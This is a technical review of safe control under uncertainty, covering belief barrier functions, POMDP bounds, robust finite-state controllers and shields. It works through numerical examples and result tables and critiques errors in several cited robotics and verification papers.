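Robots usually choose from a continuous range of speeds and steering commands, so a filter can't list all their actions. If the command u enters the equations of motion linearly, however, the filter can find the nearest safe command quickly. Suppose a robot is d metres from a wall and approaches it at speed u. With h = d, the continuous version of the inequality is

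dh/dt ≥ −α₀h, or u ≤ α₀d

At a distance of two metres and with α₀ equal to 1 per second, the robot may move at up to 2 m/s. The filter reduces the speed to 2 m/s if the robot's ordinary controller proposes 3 m/s, but leaves a proposed 1 m/s unchanged. When u has several components, the filter chooses the command that minimizes the squared distance to the proposed one under linear constraints. This is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in about a millisecond.

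Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, applied this idea to the beliefs of robots that use an extended Kalman filter. They tested it on a quadrotor exposed to disturbances and changing sensing conditions. They report that their method was safer than methods that use only the estimated state, and that it ran at up to 1,000 updates per second.

*Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (Han, Vahs and Tumova, 2025) extends the method to beliefs of any shape, representing each belief by a set of samples. In the main test, a simulated underwater robot must reach a target without hitting a moving object. Each sample is a possible position of the object and gives one possible clearance between the object and the robot. At every moment, the clearance should be positive with probability at least 0.9.

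The true 10% quantile of the clearance is unknown, so the filter uses a lower bound that is correct with 95% confidence. With 200 samples, about 20 should fall below the true quantile, but by chance there could be fewer. The bound is therefore the 13th smallest clearance instead of the 20th. The filter changes the proposed command as little as possible while keeping this bound positive.

The researchers compared this with two alternatives that use lower bounds on the average of the worst 10% and on the overall average. They ran 100 simulations for each method with 200, 1,000 and 5,000 samples.

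| Clearance measure | Collisions with 200 / 1,000 / 5,000 samples | Timeouts with 200 / 1,000 / 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile | 3 / 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0 / 1 / 1 | 9 / 10 / 5 |
| Overall average | 54 / 70 / 72 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The overall average is unreliable because the belief has several clusters, and a large clearance from one can offset a collision with another. Taking more samples probably made the results worse because it reduced the safety margin for sampling error. With the average of the worst 10%, the robot avoided nearly all collisions but sometimes got stuck.

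Han and colleagues also tested an incorrect model, in which the object moved 20% faster than the robot assumed, and 11 of 100 runs ended in a collision. A robust version of the filter reduced this to one. It allows the true probability of a low clearance to exceed the estimated one by up to ℓ = 0.09, so it has to protect against the worst 1% of samples instead of the worst 10%. With the 500 samples used in this test, it uses the second smallest clearance instead of about the 39th.

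The 2018 theorem starts from intervals for the model's probabilities, but here the user must bound the error of the resulting distribution directly. The researchers chose 0.09, a value close to the 0.1 at which the method stops working, and did not derive it from the 20% speed error.

The safety theorem assumes that the quadratic program always has a solution, so it does not cover the case where no command satisfies the constraints. In the tests, the robot received no measurements, so its belief spread out smoothly, without the jumps that an alarm causes in the machine's belief. The researchers chose this setup to represent temporary poor visibility under water, and they say that the method can include measurements under an additional assumption.

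### Safety, information and a goal

A safety filter prevents dangerous actions but doesn't ensure that the robot finishes its task, because a robot can stay safe by standing still. In March 2026, Vahs and colleagues addressed this with three separate controllers. One steers the robot's estimated position towards a goal. Another, trained by reinforcement learning, makes the robot gather information until it has located itself. The third is a safety filter, which corrects the resulting commands.

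The filter represents the belief by N particles and records the smallest safety margin each has had since the last measurement. It applies the barrier inequality to the p particles with the largest recorded margins, where p is (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 1,000 particles and δ = 0.01, p is 991. If the true state behaves like one more random particle, its margin is at least as large as the smallest among those 991 with probability at least 0.99.

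This reasoning has a small gap. The filter selects its commands using the particles, without access to the true state, so the commands may suit the particles slightly better than the true state, especially if there are few particles.

The guarantee improves on those of the earlier filters by covering the whole interval between two measurements, rather than each moment separately. Vahs and colleagues state that a run of M intervals stays safe with probability at least (1 − δ)^M, which is about 0.61 for δ = 0.01 and M = 50. This bound assumes that a robot that has been safe so far has a failure probability of at most δ in the next interval. Without that assumption, only the weaker bound 1 − Mδ follows, which is 0.5 for the same values.

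The paper's formula for choosing δ is also wrong. To keep the total risk at or below δ_a, it prescribes δ = 1 − δ_a^{1/M}. For a permitted risk of 5% over 50 intervals, this gives δ ≈ 0.058 and a guaranteed safety probability of only 5%. The correct formula is

δ = 1 − (1 − δ_a)^{1/M}

which gives about 0.001.

To extend the guarantee across measurements, the researchers assume that a measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. They did not see this happen in their experiments, but it can happen under Bayes' rule. If 1% of the belief is in the unsafe set and a measurement is 20 times as likely there as elsewhere, the share rises to about 17%. In the machine example with a limit of 0.1, the first alarm violates the assumption by raising the predicted fault probability from 0.0575 to 0.155.

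The experiments show what each controller contributes. In the first simulated task, a robot on a line must stop near the middle and avoid one end, but its sensor works best next to the end it must avoid. In the second, the robot moves in a plane and measures only its distance from an antenna. Each entry is the share of 100 runs.

| Controllers | Line: reached / safe / both | Antenna: reached / safe / both |
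|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.51 / 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.53 / 0.37 / 0.33 |
| Goal and filter | 0.51 / 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.05 / 0.98 / 0.05 |
| Goal and information | 1.00 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.97 / 0.41 / 0.40 |
| All three | 0.99 / 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.98 / 0.95 |

In the antenna task, the filter makes the goal controller safe, but the robot reaches the goal in only 5% of runs because its position estimate is too uncertain for it to get there safely. When the robot gathers information but has no filter, it nearly always reaches the goal but is usually unsafe on the way.

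The experiments also included two planners that search a tree of future beliefs. The better one succeeded in 56% of runs on the line, and neither ever reached the goal in the antenna task. On the line, a shorter planning step made both planners safer but less likely to reach the goal. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the planners maximize expected reward with a limit on expected cost, and the table measures a different objective.

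In a third task, the robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls. The researchers had to lower the required safety probability to 0.9 per interval, because otherwise the robot, starting from its initial belief, would not move. The product bound then guarantees only about a 0.5% probability of staying safe over 50 intervals. In simulations, the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings.

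The robot also got stuck in this task. After it bumped into the right wall, its belief split into several clusters. The goal controller wanted to move northeast, but the filter blocked that move because it would have taken one cluster through the forbidden area, so the robot stood still until time ran out. The researchers then made the robot switch to the most informative direction if it learned nothing for a second. This freed it in the case they show, but they don't prove that it always works.

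They then ran the controllers on a real platform that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness. The platform located itself by detecting impacts with the walls, using a particle filter with 8,000 particles that ran 50 times per second. In one run, it bumped into the top wall, passed through a narrow corridor and bumped into the wall again before reaching its goal. The paper describes individual hardware runs but gives no success rate.

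## How does the approach compare with other ways to guarantee safety?

The 2018 method differs from other methods in what it guarantees, whether it produces a policy, whether it allows for uncertain probabilities, and what limits the size of the problems it can handle. Its barrier certificate limits the belief after every history and covers probabilities that change at every step, but it can only check policies, not produce them, and it becomes impractical beyond about a dozen variables. Most other methods bound the overall probability of failure instead, and they work with finite lists of beliefs or memory states.

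### Bounds from sampled beliefs

Suppose a rover knows that exactly one of two rocks is good and may sample only one. Let y be its belief that rock 1 is the good one. Sampling rock 1 succeeds with probability y, and sampling rock 2 with probability 1 − y. If a point-based method examines only the belief y = 0.9, it finds only the plan "sample rock 1". At y = 0.3, that plan succeeds with probability 0.3, so 0.3 is a valid lower bound on the best success probability. If the method also examines y = 0.2, it finds the plan "sample rock 2", which raises the bound at y = 0.3 to 0.7.

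Interpolation gives an upper bound. The best success probability is 1 at y = 0 and 0.5 at y = 0.5. The belief y = 0.3 is an average of these two beliefs, with weights 0.4 and 0.6. A rover that learned which of the two applied could do at least as well as one that didn't, so the best probability at y = 0.3 is at most 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The lower bound is also 0.7 here, so the best probability is exactly 0.7.

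Bouton and colleagues used such bounds for requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For example, a rover may be required to sample a good rock before leaving and never sample a bad one. They translate the requirement into an automaton, a small machine that records progress, such as whether the rover has sampled a good rock. They then pair every state of the POMDP with every state of the automaton and find the pairs from which success is certain. The remaining task is to compute the probability of reaching one of those pairs.

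The agent does not have to observe its progress toward meeting the requirement, because its belief also covers the automaton's state. But in the worst case, the number of automaton states grows doubly exponentially with the number of basic statements in the requirement.

For the last step, the researchers used SARSOP, a point-based solver that concentrates on beliefs that good plans can reach. Some of their 2020 results were:

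| Task | States | Lower bound on success | Gap to upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks, small grid | 65 | 0.744 | 0.0002 | 0.4 seconds |
| Rocks, large grid | 12,545 | 0.979 | 0.0009 | 87 seconds |
| Drone avoiding detection | 2,402 | 0.94 | 0.019 | 3.5 hours |

The drone task has fewer states than the large rock task but took far longer. The drone has to consider every place outside its view where the ground agent might be, so its belief spreads over many states.

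The same experiments include a simpler requirement, to sample a good rock and then leave, for which the results can be checked by hand. The state counts correspond to two, three and eight rocks. If each rock is good with probability one half, a rover that samples them all succeeds with probability 0.75, 0.875 and 0.996 respectively. The published lower bound of 0.749 for two rocks is consistent with this, but the lower bound of 0.879 for three rocks is too high and the upper bound of about 0.991 for eight is too low. No other single probability per rock fits all three results. The method's bounds are valid in theory, but at least some of these numbers seem to come from a different model or from an error.

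The researchers set the discount factor to one, so their search, like undiscounted HSVI, is not guaranteed in general to close the gap between its bounds.

### Dividing up the belief space

Another approach replaces the infinite belief space with a finite model, called an abstraction. Norman, Parker and Zou (2017) placed a regular grid over the beliefs and solved the problem at the grid points. Interpolating between the points gives an upper bound on the best probability of success, as in the rock example. Running the resulting policy on the original model gives a lower bound. If the bounds are too far apart, the user can refine the grid.

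A grid over n states with steps of 1/m has C(n + m − 1, m) points. The machine needs only 11 points for steps of 0.1. With 12,545 states, steps as coarse as 0.5 require about 79 million points. Bouton and colleagues compared this kind of grid with SARSOP on a three-by-three grid world and found that SARSOP reached the same precision much faster.

Another way to build an abstraction is to explore only the beliefs that arise from the starting belief and stop after a while. Each belief where exploration stops needs a pessimistic value for the lower bound and an optimistic one for the upper bound. Suppose exploration of the machine stops at belief x with ten steps left, and the goal is to have no fault from then on. An agent that always resets achieves this with probability at least (1 − x) · 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82(1 − x). No policy can achieve it with probability above 1 − x. Exploring further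 replaces these rough values with better ones.

These abstractions and SARSOP assume exact probabilities. *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* cites a 2015 method by Osogami that performs robust value iteration over beliefs but does not handle temporal logic.

### Controllers with finite memory

A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory states. It picks an action based on its memory state and the latest observation, then updates its memory. Two memory states are enough to reset the machine only after two alarms in a row. With the highest failure rates, simple controllers for the machine perform as follows:

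| Rule | Highest belief in a fault | Long-run probability of a fault | Share of steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive | 0.210 | 5.9% | 0% |
| Reset after two alarms in a row | 0.192 | 5.6% | 5% |
| Reset after every alarm | 0.155 | 4.7% | 22% |

These controllers never compute a belief, so a wrong nominal model cannot mislead them while they run. They are also easy to check.

Finding a good controller is harder. Cubuktepe, Jansen and Topcu, three of the four researchers behind the 2018 paper, worked on this problem in two later projects. Both use a variable r_s for the probability of success from state s and a variable σ(s, a) for the probability that the controller picks action a there. States that produce the same observation must share the same action probabilities. The main condition is

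r_s ≤ Σ_a σ(s, a) · Σ_{s′} P(s, a, s′) · r_{s′}

for every transition function P within the intervals. This is infinitely many conditions, and each multiplies unknown action probabilities by unknown values.

The right-hand side is linear in P, so its minimum lies at a corner of the set of valid distributions. *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* therefore lists all the corners. If an action leads to three states, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, the corners are the six orderings of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The list excludes the invalid combinations in the 2018 box, but it can be long. Ten successors, each with a probability between 0.05 and 0.16, give 1,260 corners.

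*Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* avoids the list by using duality. Suppose the three successors have values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and probabilities u₁, u₂ and u₃. Because the probabilities add up to one, the average value is

0.8 + 0.1u₁ − 0.4u₃

Since u₁ is at least 0.2 and u₃ is at most 0.5, the average is at least 0.62. This bound is the exact worst case, and deriving it doesn't require listing any corners. The solver only has to find a suitable baseline, here 0.8, and multipliers for the interval limits. The number of multipliers grows linearly with the number of successors. To make this step exact, the researchers first transform the model so that the controller's choices and uncertain outcomes happen in separate states.

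The second project still has products of unknowns, and its solver replaces each one with a linear approximation around the previous solution. Suppose that in the previous solution an action had probability 0.5 and its successor had value 0.8. For 0.6 and 0.9, the approximation gives 0.53, close to the exact product of 0.54. For 0.9 and 0.4, which are further from the previous solution, it gives 0.52, while the exact product is 0.36. The algorithm therefore limits how far each step may move. After each step, it also computes the new controller's worst-case performance exactly. The guarantee comes from this check, so a poor approximation may waste time but cannot cause the algorithm to accept a bad controller.

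The search finds only a local optimum, so it can fail even when a suitable controller exists. It also considers only controllers that give every available action a positive probability. For the machine with the "overdrive" action, such a controller would overdrive occasionally. This might barely change the average risk, but it would violate a limit that the belief must satisfy after every history. An engineer who wants that stricter limit has to remove the action before the search.

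Memory can make the guarantee more cautious than necessary. The algorithm pairs each state with each memory state and lets the unknown probabilities differ between pairs. Even if the machine's true failure rate is constant, the analysis also covers the case where the rate rises from 0.02 to 0.05 after the first alarm.

### How large are the problems?

The 2020 experiments on robust controllers used models far too large for general polynomial certificates. *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* tested an aircraft model with 175,861 states, where the solver had to find a memoryless policy that avoids a collision with probability at least 0.93. This took about 2 minutes when the probability of a correct observation was exactly 0.95, 11 minutes for an interval from 0.90 to 0.95, and 22 minutes for one from 0.75 to 0.95. When the required probability of avoiding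 a collision was raised to 0.95 with the widest interval, the solver found no policy within an hour.

The duality method also handled a larger aircraft model with 476,009 states, on which the earlier method ran out of memory. When the researchers varied the interval for the intruder's choice of acceleration, the success probabilities were 0.997, 0.976 and 0.76, probably in order from the narrowest interval to the widest. The researchers appear to list them in the opposite order, but a policy that achieves 0.997 for the widest interval would achieve at least that for the narrower ones inside it. The policy for the narrowest interval had a worst-case success probability of only 0.55 when applied to the widest.

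The other example was a spacecraft that switches between 36 orbits to avoid other objects. The probability of a correct switch or detection lay between 0.50 and 0.95. Policies computed for exact probabilities had up to 60 percentage points more risk of a close encounter when the probabilities could vary within their intervals. Adding memory to the controller reduced the number of orbit switches in the trajectories shown, from 17 without memory to 4 with five memory states. The smallest spacecraft model had 36,048 states, so a general quadratic certificate over its beliefs would have about 650 million coefficients.

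*Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) continues this line of work. Its algorithm alternates between finding the worst-case probabilities for the current controller and using a neural network to find a better controller for those probabilities.

### Treating the unknown probabilities as an opponent

In August 2026, Latha and colleagues published a translation from robust POMDPs to games that adds a turn for the opponent after each action. If the machine is working and the agent drives, the opponent picks a failure rate of 0.02 or 0.05. Picking each half the time gives a rate of 0.035, and other mixtures give the rest of the interval, so a finite number of moves can represent infinitely many probabilities.

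The translation is exact for objectives such as safety and linear temporal logic if the probabilities for different states and actions are independent and each set of allowed distributions has finitely many corners. The translation's size grows linearly with the size of the model. However, the model must list every corner, so the example with ten successors would need 1,260 moves for a single action.

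An engineer can then use any algorithm for these games, but the translation does not make the problems easier to solve. Deciding whether the agent can stay safe with probability 1 takes linear time if the agent sees the state, but can take exponential time if it does not. It is still unknown whether any algorithm can decide if the agent can reach a target with probability 1 when the opponent also has limited information. Since safety with a threshold below 1 is undecidable, a practical method has to compute bounds instead or restrict the agent's memory.

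### Shields

A shield is a filter that blocks any action after which it cannot guarantee safety. In its strictest form, it ignores exact probabilities and tracks only which states are possible. Suppose the robot at the door to the staircase assigns 99% probability to the door being locked. The shield still stops the robot from pushing the door, because it might be open. If the robot locks the door first, only one state remains possible and the shield allows the push.

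The designer computes in advance the sets of possible states from which the agent can stay safe forever. The computation starts with all sets that contain no unsafe state, then repeatedly removes those from which every action might lead to an excluded set. The shield allows any action that is certain to lead to a remaining set, and another planner or a learning algorithm chooses among the allowed actions.

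A shield doesn't need exact probabilities as long as it includes every transition that could occur, so it can handle probability intervals without extra work. But n states can form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, or about a million for 20 states. Strict shields are also useless when every action carries some risk. Both "drive" and "reset" might cause a fault in the machine, so a strict shield couldn't allow any action.

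A softer shield allows an action if the agent could still stay safe afterwards with probability at least, say, 0.99. Point-based methods can bound this probability when the model is exact. However, the risks add up if the shield applies the same threshold at every step without counting earlier risk, so the designer has to set a limit on total risk and subtract the risk already taken.

### Systems with hidden continuous states

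*Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* computes the probability that a system stays safe throughout a fixed number of steps. After one drive and an alarm with θ = 0.05, the machine is working with probability 0.845. This includes a probability of 0.036 that it was faulty at the start and has since recovered, so the probability that it has worked throughout is 0.809. The method tracks this smaller probability instead of the belief about the present state.

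Dynamic programming then works backwards from the last step, choosing the best action and averaging over the possible measurements. The solver approximates the values with a point-based method, using either cells or Gaussian mixtures for the temperature.

In the 2014 experiment, a heater had to keep a room between 17.5 and 22 °C for five steps. The computation took 50 seconds with temperature cells 0.1 °C wide and the coarsest measurement grid, and about 30 hours with 0.01 °C cells and the finest measurement grid. Gaussian mixtures took 6 to 93 minutes. All versions produced nearly the same policy, which turned the heater off above about 18.7 °C. The researchers judged the method practical only for problems with a few modes and two or three continuous dimensions.

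The paper claims that its computed safety probability is a lower bound, but this isn't guaranteed. Sampling beliefs and dividing up the measurements can only lower the computed probability, while dividing the temperatures into cells can raise it. The estimates fell when the researchers used smaller cells, so the coarser estimates may have been too high. The researchers also proved that the error is at most proportional to the cell width. Subtracting this maximum error gives a valid lower bound, though it may be very low.

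### Which methods give sound bounds?

The guarantees differ by method, so the 2018 objection that approximate methods give none is too broad:

| Method | Guarantee | Produces a policy? | Handles intervals? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier certificate | Limit on the belief after every history | No | Yes | Number of variables |
| Point-based methods | Lower bound on the best probability, often an upper bound too | Yes | Not in the standard form | Number of beliefs good plans can reach |
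| Belief grids | Upper and lower bounds on the best probability | Yes | Not in the standard form | Number of grid points |
| Robust finite-state controllers | Worst-case probability for the controller found | Yes | Yes | Local optima and memory size |
| Strict shields | No unsafe state, ever | A set of allowed actions | Yes | Number of sets of possible states |
| Cells over continuous states | Estimate with an error bound | Yes | No | Two or three dimensions |

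An engineer can rely on the lower bound from a point-based method when the probabilities are known. If they are known only to lie within intervals, checking a finite-state controller exactly gives a sound lower bound on the best guaranteed probability of success. It gives no upper bound, so the engineer cannot tell how much better another controller might be.

The published experiments allow almost no direct comparison with barrier certificates. The small rock task of Bouton and colleagues has the same number of states and actions as a four-by-four grid with two rocks, which is the size of the Mars rover example. But it has no sand dune or intervals, and its bounds are on the probability of completing a task, not on the rover's confidence. The only figures available for comparison on the rover task are the worst-case values that Ahmadi and colleagues computed for a fixed policy using PRISM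 and Storm.

### When is a certificate the better choice?

Certificates have an advantage when the belief itself matters, as in the privacy application. They also suit small systems that must be safe under any policy and from a range of starting beliefs. One function can cover all these cases, whereas point-based solvers usually start from a single belief.

A finite method is the better choice when the system has thousands of states, or when the engineer needs a policy or wants to know how often the system will fail. If most transitions are impossible, as in the aircraft and spacecraft models, finite methods can skip them, while a certificate still tends to link all its variables.

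An engineer can also combine the two approaches by choosing a finite-state controller and certifying the belief under it. For the rule "reset after two alarms in a row", the proof needs one limit for each situation:

| Latest observations | Limit on x | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| None yet, or silence | 0.05 | Drive |
| One alarm | 0.155 | Drive |
| Two or more alarms in a row | 0.192 | Reset |

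A belief within one of these limits is always within the next limit after one step, even if the failure rates change at every step. The true posterior therefore never exceeds 0.192. The proof needs only one belief variable because the controller does not use a nominal belief.
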